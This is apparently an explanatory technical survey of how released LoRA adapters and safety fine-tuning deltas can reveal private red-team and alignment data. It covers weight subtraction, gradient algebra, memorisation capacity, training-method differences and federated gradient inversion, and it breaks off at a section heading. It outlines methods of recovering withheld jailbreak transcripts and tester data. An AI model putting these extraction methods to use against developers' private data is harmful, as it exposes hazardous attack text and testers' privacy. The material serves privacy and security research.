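# What released adapters and safety fine-tuning deltas reveal about private red-team and alignment data

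## Released adapters and the private data behind them

Developers usually train a large language model in several rounds. In the first and longest, they train it to predict text from a huge general collection. Later rounds, called fine-tuning, adjust the resulting weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) using much smaller sets of chosen examples. The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model. Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as its developer intends.

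Many developers publish a model's weights but not the data used to fine-tune it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, cite Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose base and tuned models anyone can download without the fine-tuning data. The weights have plenty of room for traces of that data, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes and a fine-tuning set often takes up less than one gigabyte. How much of the data an outsider can recover depends on what the developer released and on what counts as recovery.

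Developers release fine-tuned weights in several forms. An adapter is a small file of added weights that the user loads on top of the base model. By the end of 2023, Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, held more than 12,000 adapters of the most common type, LoRA (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025, *LoRA-Leak*). A merged checkpoint is a complete set of weights with the fine-tuning changes already included. Some developers publish a series of checkpoints. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its small OLMo-2 model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and at 13 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured all of these checkpoints. A safety update is a new version of a model already in use, retrained to correct some behaviour, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two.

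### The adapter and the delta

Take one weight matrix of the base model, W₀, with d rows and k columns, and call the same matrix after tuning W. The delta is W − W₀, collected over every matrix in the model. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of the delta vary freely. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts it to the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the scale of the change. Training updates only A and B, while W₀ stays frozen. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for an unconstrained delta. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced the method and applied it to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Using a rank of 4 and adapting only some of the matrices reduced the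 file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

B starts at zero, so the product starts at zero too and the model begins as an exact copy of its base. Training then builds up the delta step by step, each step following a gradient computed on a batch of examples. (A starts from random values, so the finished product also carries some trace of that random start.)

An adapter and a full delta are the same kind of object, and *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) uses one symbol for both. It describes LoRA updates as commonly released on their own, whereas *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) describes merging as typical. For someone trying to read the delta, this difference in release practice matters less than it appears to.

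### Recovering the delta by subtraction

If the base model is public, a developer who merges an adapter into it and releases only the merged weights hides little. An outsider can subtract the base weights from the merged ones, which in exact arithmetic leaves the adapter's scaled update, (α/r)BA. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) spells out this identity. Hu and colleagues had already proposed subtracting BA from merged weights to recover the base weights, W₀, so that a server could switch quickly between tasks.

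The original A and B cannot be recovered from their product, because many pairs of factors have the same product, but an equivalent pair is easy to compute. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) subtract the base checkpoint from the tuned one and apply a truncated singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the closest matrix of a chosen rank. This requires no training data or gradients. They tested it on fully fine-tuned Amazon Nova models, a harder case than a merged adapter because nothing forces the delta to have low rank. At rank 32, the extracted adapters kept only 35% to 44% of the delta's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) but performed almost as well as the full models. On one question-answering test, the smallest model scored 83.5% with the extracted adapter and 85.0% with all its tuned weights. The delta of a merged LoRA already has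 rank r, so truncating it at rank r loses nothing apart from rounding.

Most released checkpoints store weights at limited precision, so rounding can erase many small changes from training. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values lie roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart, and a change of less than half that gap rounds back to the old value. Shiromani counted the weights left bit-for-bit unchanged in public releases. The share was about 1% in the supervised stages of Ai2's Olmo-3, but 26% to 79% in preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The shares differ because the supervised stages moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, and the preference stages by around 0.1%.

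An ordinary delta keeps most of its effect when rounded to BF16. Shiromani repeated the preference stage of the small OLMo-2 model at higher precision, then rounded the result to BF16. Almost half the weights returned to their starting values, but the delta's effect on the model's predictions, relative to the delta's size, changed by only 3%.

Merging an adapter into a model's weights can erase most of a small update through rounding. Sandha and colleagues trained a LoRA for Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, and deliberately kept it tiny, with a median change of 1.5% of one rounding step. Merging into BF16 erased 66% of the update's norm and substantially changed its direction (the cosine similarity to the trained update was about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same direction). Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's lower-precision release erased 93%, and the matrices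 stored in 4 bits did not change at all. In such a case, an outsider who subtracts the base weights from the merged weights gets a poor copy of the trained adapter. They still get the full difference between the released model and its base, since whatever rounding removed has no effect on the released model either. An adapter file published at full precision avoids this loss, so it preserves more of the trained update than the merged weights do.

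Subtraction also requires the right starting checkpoint. Vasani and colleagues note that direct extraction is impossible if the developer never released the base model. If only the first and last checkpoints are public, the delta combines all the training between them, including conversation, mathematics, coding, and safety. With a series of checkpoints, an outsider can isolate one stage. A safety update to an already public model may be the most exposed case, because the difference between the two versions may contain little besides the safety training.

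### What developers keep back, and why

Researchers often use "alignment data" broadly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any targeted collection of data that steers a model's behaviour, including data for mathematics and long-document reasoning. Developers guard only part of this data for safety reasons.

Much of this private data starts with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A red-team transcript records one such attempt and the model's replies. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what testers typically write down: the prompts and replies, the category of the problem, a risk level and the reasons for choosing it. A developer can turn the prompts into training examples by attaching the reply it wants, often a refusal. It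 can also build preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, uses a forget set made up of the examples whose influence should be removed.

These collections can be large. By Barbero and colleagues' count, OLMo 2 was trained on 939,000 supervised examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 reinforcement-learning prompts. They chose this model because Ai2 publishes all of that data, and an attempt to recover training data can only be scored against the original.

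The most obvious reason to keep this data private is that it is hazardous. Transcripts of successful attacks contain both the harmful reply and the wording that produced it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) before it is widely known can speed up misuse, and they call for strict access controls. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) likewise suggests that evaluators hold back results for fear of inspiring attackers. A subtler risk is that an attacker who knows which phrasings a developer trained against can concentrate on the ones it missed.

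Red-team data also raises privacy concerns. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, found 916 attacks in Anthropic's data that sought personal information, and had to filter details such as addresses and telephone numbers from the transcripts. Each record also carries an anonymous tester ID, so a reader can group all the offensive text one person wrote for the job.

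The data is also expensive to produce. The same team estimated that it spent at least $60,000 on crowdworker pay, and that the full cost was at least ten times that. A rival who gets the data, or something equally useful, avoids that expense.

Anthropic still published its dataset. Ganguli and colleagues judged that the benefit to research outweighed the risk that someone would use the transcripts to train a harmful model, though they were uneasy about having made the decision largely alone. More recent projects have released only part of their material. *DACE* (2026), on adversarial training for safety, withholds the weights of its attacking model, publishes a cleaned archive of attacks, and gives access to the full archive only to those who sign an agreement against misuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) releases the weights of its post-trained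 models but not their responses, and identifies each prompt only by number and source. Those prompts all came from published collections, so anyone can look them up. If they had come from a private red-team set, outsiders could not do so, and the weights would be their main source of information about the prompts.

### Where an outsider starts

Ran and colleagues point out that a LoRA is useless without its base model, so the publisher normally names the base in the adapter's description. Someone who downloads a public adapter can therefore normally get both sets of weights. They can run the base model or the adapted one on any text, read the probability it gives to each word, and compute gradients. They also have the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and the chat template, the fixed markers that show where a user's turn or the assistant's turn begins.

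Developers typically introduce the chat template only after general pretraining, so its markers are tied specifically to the examples an outsider wants to extract. Barbero and colleagues base their extraction method on this link, and note that users of closed models do not normally control the template.

The outsider doesn't have the data, the order in which it was used in training, or the random seed (the number that fixes the training program's random choices). Settings such as the learning rate are often missing too. Ran and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know even the general field of the data, while Morris and colleagues assume one who knows the optimiser and the number of training steps. Results that rely on this extra knowledge may not carry over to a release with no documentation.

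Training without the original data order can still produce a delta of about the right size. Shiromani repeated the OLMo-2 stage with two different orders, and both runs produced a delta within 1% of the released one in size. Replaying the original training is harder without the order, because that stage worked through 378,301 preference pairs in 2,955 steps, and the released delta is only the sum of the updates from those steps.

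### Five grades of disclosure

"Recovering the data" can mean anything from guessing its topic to reproducing a training transcript. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a library's reading assistant on 2,000 examples in which a reader asks how a novel ends, and the assistant declines and offers a summary without spoilers. The developer publishes the adapter but keeps the examples private.

| Grade | What the outsider obtains | In the library example |
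|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the data is about | The tuning taught the assistant not to give away endings |
| Style and make-up | What the examples look like, and in what proportions | Most prompts are one-line questions, half concern detective stories, and refusals open with an apology |
| Membership | Whether an example already in hand was in the set | "Who stole the lighthouse keeper's watch?" was one of the 2,000 prompts |
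| Functional recovery | Different data that trains a model to nearly the same performance | Questions about film endings from a public forum, which teach the base model to decline about as reliably |
| Text | The examples themselves, exactly or closely | "I'd hate to spoil it, but here is how the story begins," as the developer wrote it |

The grades are ordered only roughly by seriousness, and success at one does not imply success at those above it in the table. The test in the third row, usually called membership inference, requires the outsider to already have a candidate to test. Functional recovery can succeed without recovering a single original sentence. Morris and colleagues, for example, select useful training data from public web documents that do not overlap with the true set. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) treats reconstructing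 examples and retraining a model as separate goals, and reports that attacks aimed at them behave differently enough to need separate handling.

The last grade has no sharp boundary. Barbero and colleagues show an arithmetic question from OLMo 2 that matches a training example in wording, worked solution and answer, but offers different wrong options. A character-by-character comparison scores the pair at 0.70, below the 0.9 that researchers often require before they speak of memorisation, meaning a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples. A comparison by meaning scores it at 0.986. Near-copies like this belong with text because they reveal most of what the developer wrote. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching, which leaves out such near-copies, misses at least nine-tenths of what an outsider can extract.

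How much each grade matters depends on why the developer kept the data private. A competitor who wants the performance needs only functional recovery. The main risk to a tester's privacy is recovery of the text, although a membership test could confirm a suspicion that a particular message was in the data. Hazardous instructions are also harmful when their text is recovered. For a forget set, or a safety update that fixes a single unpublicised weakness, revealing the subject alone may expose what the developer wanted to hide.

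## How training examples become a weight change

Fine-tuning repeats one operation, often thousands of times. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the words it should predict. It then computes the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, one step changes the weights θ as follows:

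θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

Here gₜ is the average gradient over the batch at step t, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Adding up all T steps gives the delta:

Δ = −η(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_T₋₁)

Every batch has a term in this sum.

Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's size. The delta is still a sum of steps, but each step blends the current batch's gradient with those of earlier batches, and the division lets a weight with a small, steady gradient move as far as one with a large gradient.

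The terms also affect each other, because each step computes its gradient at weights that earlier steps have already moved. Suppose training uses batch a and then batch b, whose gradients at the starting weights are g_a and g_b. By the time the program reaches b, the weights have moved by −ηg_a, and b's gradient has become roughly g_b − ηH_b g_a, where H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of b's loss. The delta after both steps is approximately

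−η(g_a + g_b) + η²H_b g_a

If the batches came in the opposite order, the last term would be η²H_a g_b, so the order of the data has a small effect on the weight change. This effect is added into the same numbers as the other effects of training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) derives similar corrections for longer sequences of batches.

With a small learning rate, these corrections may matter little. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) analyses training that takes one step per pass over the data. After one pass, the delta is exactly −η times the base model's gradient on the whole dataset. After several passes, it is still approximately a multiple of that gradient, with an error of order η². On image benchmarks, *Model Merging* (2026) found that the first pass's gradient dominated the rest of training in both size and direction. If the same is true of language models, a delta resembles a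 gradient that anyone with the base model can compute for any text they choose. This approximation may be less accurate for a run with thousands of Adam steps.

### The gradient of one linear layer

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. At each token position i, a linear layer multiplies an input vector xᵢ by its weight matrix W to produce an output, yᵢ = Wxᵢ. The output error eᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to yᵢ. It describes how the loss would respond to a small change in yᵢ.

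The weight in row a and column b of W affects only entry a of the output, in proportion to entry b of the input. Its gradient at one position is therefore entry a of eᵢ times entry b of xᵢ. Doing this for every weight and adding up all n positions in the batch gives the layer's gradient:

G = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + eₙxₙᵀ

If the loss is averaged over the batch, the errors also include a factor for the batch size. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses the same product of input and error to count the compute required for training. Each term is a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same input vector. If the batch had only one position, any nonzero row of G would give the direction of x₁. Attacks that reconstruct examples from a single shared gradient exploit this. A position with zero output error adds nothing to G, whatever text is there.

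### The gradients of A and B

With s standing for the scale α/r, the LoRA formula is W = W₀ + sBA. Applying the chain rule gives the gradients of B and A:

∇_B L = sGAᵀ = s[e₁(Ax₁)ᵀ + … + eₙ(Axₙ)ᵀ]

∇_A L = sBᵀG = s[(Bᵀe₁)x₁ᵀ + … + (Bᵀeₙ)xₙᵀ]

Both formulas compress the full gradient, as *AltLoRA* (2025) points out. At rank 16, Ax reduces a 4,096-number input to 16 numbers before it enters B's gradient. In A's gradient the input is intact, but Bᵀe has reduced the error to 16 numbers. (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives the same identities with the names of the two matrices swapped.)

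B starts at zero, so A's gradient, sBᵀG, is zero at the first step and only B moves. With plain gradient descent, B becomes −ηsG₀A₀ᵀ, and the layer's weights change by

sB₁A₀ = −ηs²G₀A₀ᵀA₀

This is the full gradient multiplied by a random projection, A₀ᵀA₀. At the second step B is no longer zero, so A starts to change. Its gradient is −ηs²A₀G₀ᵀG₁, which includes the product of gradients from two different batches.

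If A stayed at its starting value, the finished delta would be the sum of the full gradients, multiplied by the same projection. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) gives this description of LoRA as an approximation for small steps. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) reaches the same result for a frozen A and interprets the projection as random noise added to each batch's gradient. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) finds that training A changes the result by order η³, where η is the learning rate, and concludes that A acts more as a random perturbation than as a store of knowledge.

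This conclusion is safer for short runs than for long ones. Thinking Machines Lab notes that changes to A have little effect while B is small, but more as B grows. In the lab's full runs on two instruction and reasoning datasets, B ended with a larger spectral norm than A (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). After a long run, A may therefore carry a good deal of information about the training inputs.

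### Why the positions cannot be separated uniquely

Even a single LoRA gradient could have come from many different inputs. Adding any vector v with Av = 0 to an input x leaves both the compressed input Ax and B's gradient unchanged. If x has 4,096 dimensions and the rank is 16, there are at least 4,080 independent choices of v.

Adding the positions together loses more information. If the output errors are the columns of a matrix E and the inputs are the columns of X, then the sum is G = EXᵀ. For any invertible matrix M of the right size, the errors EM and the inputs X(M⁻¹)ᵀ give the same G. For example, suppose the library assistant trained to decline to reveal endings gets two questions about different novels. If the layer has the same output error e at one position in each question, with inputs x₁ and x₂, the two terms add up to e(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ. Infinitely many pairs of inputs have the sum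 x₁ + x₂.

A batch of 16 examples with 500 tokens each has 8,000 positions. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the inputs and errors at those positions total 65.5 million numbers. B's gradient at rank 16 has 65,536 entries, so there are 1,000 unknowns for every known value. Later batches add millions more unknowns, but the adapter keeps the same number of entries and its delta never exceeds rank 16.

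The unknowns are partly constrained, though. The inputs come from actual text, the base model determines which vectors a given text produces, and every other layer adds its own equations. So although the algebra rules out solving for the examples directly, an outsider can still guess a text, compute its gradient, and compare it with the delta. How well this works depends on how many plausible texts fit the delta about equally well.

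### Which words the model learns to predict

A word leaves a more direct trace when it is a prediction target than when it is only context. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to those scores is p minus a vector with a 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere, so a gradient descent step pushes up only the target token's score. Context words affect the inputs and the probabilities, but they don't get a 1 in that vector.

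In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt x and an answer y. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the loss as a sum over the answer's tokens only:

L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns. The prompt appears only after the bar because it is context and not a prediction target, a practice called loss masking. In the library example, the assistant is trained to predict "I'd hate to spoil it" but not "Who stole the lighthouse keeper's watch?" The question still affects the delta, since the answer positions use information from it through the attention layers, and output errors flow back through those layers to the question's positions. If the developer leaves out the mask, every token of the question after the first becomes a target too.

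Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on preference pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, define the margin

m = β[log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training and β is a constant. With σ as the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, the loss and its gradient are

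L = −log σ(m)

∇L = −β σ(−m)[∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. At the start, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight σ(−m) of one half. Once the model has learned a pair well, the pair's margin m is large, so it adds little to later weight changes.

In DPO, the prompt is not a training target even without a mask. If the loss scored the prompt together with each answer, log π(x) would appear in both halves of the margin and cancel. Any opening words that the two answers share also cancel. The rest of the rejected answer does not cancel, and its words enter the gradient as targets with the opposite sign. This matters for red-team data because the rejected answer may be the harmful reply.

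Reinforcement learning goes further and removes the developer's answers from the targets. The model writes its own answers to a prompt, and a reward function scores them. In the version that Morris and colleagues print, the gradient of the expected reward R is

∇J = E[R(y) Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

with y sampled from the model itself. GRPO, a widely used variant, samples a group of answers to each prompt and replaces R with each answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to that part of the gradient. For example, a red-team prompt that the model already refuses every time leaves no trace through the reward at that step.

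| Training method | Text whose probability the step changes directly | Is the prompt's own text a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with loss masking | The developer's answer | No |
| Supervised, without masking | The prompt and the developer's answer | Yes |
| DPO | The preferred answer (up) and the rejected answer (down) | No, it cancels |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers the model wrote itself | No |

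Thinking Machines Lab also argues that reinforcement learning supplies far less information. A supervised example can provide some bits for every token, while an attempt with a single reward provides about one bit. By this count, training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits. However, the proof limits only what the gradient can reveal about the reward function, not what it can reveal about the prompt and the sampled answer, which the gradient also depends on. The one-bit figure therefore gives developers less assurance against leaked prompts than it seems to.

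### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter can't reveal more about its data than it stores, so its size roughly limits what it can reveal. For a matrix with k inputs and d outputs, a LoRA of rank r trains r(d + k) parameters, the count that *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 blocks with seven linear layers each. In each block, d + k is 8,192 for each of the query and output layers, 5,120 for each of the key and value layers, and 18,432 for each of the three feed-forward layers, for a total of 81,920. A rank-16 adapter on every linear layer therefore has 41.9 million trained parameters, while a rank-1 adapter on only the query and value layers has 426,000.

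The usual estimate of how much a model can memorise comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences have no general pattern to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. The total amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added.

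Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts of 30 tokens each. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so encoding 30 random tokens would take about 510 bits. Real text is much more predictable, so it takes fewer bits. Thinking Machines Lab puts typical training data at about 1 bit per token, or 30 bits per prompt. Short prompts provide little context for predicting each token, so 4 bits per token, or 120 bits per prompt, may be a more cautious guess.

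| | Rank 16, all linear layers | Rank 1, query and value layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 41.9 million | 0.43 million |
| Room at 3.6 bits each | 151 million bits (about 19 megabytes) | 1.5 million bits (about 0.19 megabytes) |
| Room for each of 10,000 prompts | 15,100 bits | 153 bits |

The larger adapter could hold the whole set about 30 times over, even if the prompts were random strings. The smaller one could hold the set if the prompts are ordinary text, but at 120 bits per prompt, that would use nearly all its capacity.

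The 3.6-bit figure needs some adjustment for adapters. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained from scratch for a million steps, whereas an adapter is trained on top of a frozen network. The figure also depends on what counts as stored information. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact.

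*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test on adapters. On a base model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 LoRA on every layer 3.40, a rank-1 LoRA 2.39, and a rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers alone 2.03. The choice of layers mattered more on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model. With about 400,000 trained parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, compared with 0.53 for one on the attention layers, although the attention result was sensitive to the learning rate. At 0.53 bits per parameter, the small Llama adapter would have room for only 23 bits per prompt, less than even highly predictable text would need.

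These measurements come from adapters trained to memorise as much as possible, for up to 256,000 steps on the small model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny share of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues also trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters to do three-digit addition. To isolate memorisation, they measured how much better the adapter compressed its 2,000 training answers than comparable unseen ones, then subtracted the same gap for control adapters trained on other sums. Supervised tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and GRPO about 57, at nearly the same accuracy. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have stored more than 4 million bits.

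### What very small updates can do

A delta can change a model's behaviour considerably while holding almost no data. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2026 with TinyLoRA, which replaces A and B with fixed matrices and trains only a short list of numbers shared across all layers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Training 13 numbers raised the model's test score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

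An update made of thirteen 16-bit numbers takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The fixed matrices used with it do not depend on the data, so the update can't carry more than 208 bits about the training set. That is about enough to specify 12 random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, and far too little to specify 7,500 problems.

Their explanation is that the model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, such as by making solutions longer. The 15-point gain also seems to partly reflect the test set-up. With a different training set and prompt format, the model scored 88.2% on the same benchmark before training, and training 13 parameters raised that to 91.8%. They tested only mathematics, so it is unclear whether refusals can be taught with so few parameters. If they can, a developer could release a safety update too small to contain the training prompts, though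 the change in the model's behaviour might still reveal their subject.

### Memorisation by training method

Based on the comparison of targets, supervised answers should be the easiest text to recover from a model, and reinforcement-learning prompts among the hardest. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested both, along with preference data, in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model on human judgements, then uses its scores to train the language model. The team generated 6,554 Python examples and fed them into different stages of this process. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given the beginning, produced a near-copy of the target (an edit distance of at most 10% of its length) and a control model trained without the example did not.

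| How the examples entered training | Model | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% |
| Training data for the reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | under 0.5% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B and 7B | 18.2% and 19.5% |

The preference method here was IPO, a relative of DPO that also trains on the answers directly. The low figure for prompts held even after 70 passes over the data, with the weakest penalty for moving away from the starting model. (Repetition can still matter: other work has got reinforcement-learning prompts back out of a model.)

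The gap between preference learning and RLHF is large, but it was measured across different models and depends on the data. A second set of examples contained invented file paths with people's names in them, each path repeated about 15 times. A model fine-tuned directly on these examples reproduced the paths in 50% of completions. The rate was zero when the examples trained only the reward model, and IPO's memorisation rate on this set was 0.6%. So preference learning can leak less than supervised tuning, even when its loss includes the private text.

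A model can retain examples it memorised during supervised fine-tuning even after a later stage of reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues found that, of 319 examples a model had memorised during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. A delta released after a final reinforcement-learning stage may therefore still contain answers from the supervised stage.

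To study why the methods differ, Tan and colleagues planted secret codes among synthetic personnel records, with each code appearing only as the answer to a question. An eight-digit code carries 26.4 bits. Supervised tuning stored 4.5 of them when the code appeared once in the training set, 18.9 when it appeared four times, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. (These counts are per pass, and training made three passes.) GRPO stored none, because the model never produced a correct eight-digit code by chance and so never received a reward for one. GRPO did store some information from sums, because the model usually got them right and those correct answers could be rewarded.

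By analogy, reinforcement learning should store little of a developer's unusual wording, such as an unpublished evaluation answer, because the model would hardly ever write it unprompted. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a refusal that the model already tends to give. But the experiment covered only two synthetic tasks and one small model, and the secrets in it were answers. In red-team data the sensitive text is often the prompt, and neither method trains the model to produce the prompt when the developer masks the loss on it.

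### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Two studies from 2025 compared how much text models memorise under LoRA and under full fine-tuning. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 samples from each model, and used a plagiarism detector to compare the samples with the training data. When they repeated each training example 20 times, more than half of the samples from the smallest model contained paraphrased copying under full fine-tuning. With a rank-16 LoRA, all forms of copying stayed near zero at every model size and level of repetition.

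This test probably makes LoRA look safer than it is. Wang and Li report a single learning rate for all their methods, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. The LoRA models may simply have learned less, and they scored somewhat lower on task performance. The attack was also weak, since it only gave the model a start marker and checked what it generated.

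Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues ran a tougher test in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025). They mixed real medical records into question-and-answer data, repeated 30% of the records ten times, and tuned the learning rate for each model. They then prompted the tuned models with up to 500 tokens from a record to see whether they produced the next 50. LoRA reduced memorisation up to tenfold with little loss of accuracy, both when three parties trained a model jointly and when one party held all the data.

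The protection depended heavily on rank. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, trained by a single party:

| LoRA rank | Exact recall, records seen once per pass | Exact recall, records repeated ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
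| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

As the rank increased from 4 to 128, recall of repeated records rose from zero to more than a third, while accuracy hardly changed. A developer who chooses a high rank as a precaution may therefore get more memorisation and little other benefit. Records that appeared once per pass remained hard to extract at every rank.

Safety data may be more repetitive than it seems, because a developer may attach the same stock refusal to thousands of different tester prompts. The refusal is then both a prediction target and a heavily repeated string. This combination favours memorisation most, and neither condition holds for a prompt that appears only once and is masked from the loss.

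### When the leaked text is older than the delta

Text that a tuned model produces may not come from its tuning data. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained rank-32 adapters with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. They excluded addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name, and counted a success if any sampled answer contained the exact address.

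The number of addresses recovered rose from 31 to 74 on DeepSeek-V3.1, from 10 to 27 on Qwen3.5-397B, and from 1 to 10 on Qwen3-8B. None of the models produced any of the 100 invented control addresses, so the real addresses they recovered came from their original training. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.8%, so fewer refusals don't explain its increase. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the published figures come from each model's best checkpoint.

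The adapter in this case only made it easier to extract an address that the base model had already memorized. An outsider could easily conclude that the address was in the private data, because the tuned model gives it out and the base model almost never does. The same mistake is possible with a safety update. If a tuned model produces a striking prompt or a harmful instruction, the base model may have memorized the text during pretraining, and comparing the two models' outputs can't show where it came from.

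## What gradient inversion in federated learning shows about a finished adapter

The most complete recoveries of private text from a weight change come from research on federated learning, a way for several parties to train one model without pooling their data. Hospitals might use it for patient records, or an email provider for its customers' messages. A server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the change in the weights. The server adds the average of these changes to the model and starts another round.

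In the simplest version, FedSGD, a participant sends the gradient from one batch. In FedAvg, it takes several training steps first and sends the resulting weights, which needs less communication. Participants can reduce communication further by training only an adapter. Each version is private only if the update doesn't reveal the examples used to compute it. Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct those examples from the update.

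A released adapter is also a weight change computed from private data. Whether the same attacks would work on it depends on what information the attacks require from an update and how much of that information remains after a full training run.

### What one word's gradient gives away

Take a layer with three inputs, two outputs and a bias (a constant added to each output). A participant trains on the single word "lighthouse", which the model represents as the input vector x = (2, −1, 3), and the output errors are e = (0.5, −0.2). Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one of the errors:

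row 1 = 0.5 × (2, −1, 3) = (1, −0.5, 1.5)

row 2 = −0.2 × (2, −1, 3) = (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6)

The gradient of the bias is e. The server receives both gradients, divides row 1 by 0.5, and gets (2, −1, 3). It then looks up which word has that vector.

Adding a second word, "keeper", with input (1, 4, 0) and errors (0.5, 0.3), changes the rows to (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and (−0.1, 1.4, −0.6) and the bias gradient to (1, 0.1). Dividing row 1 by its bias gradient, 1, now gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the average of the two words' input vectors. The division recovers an input exactly only when a single input contributed to that row.

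### Guessing the data and matching its gradient

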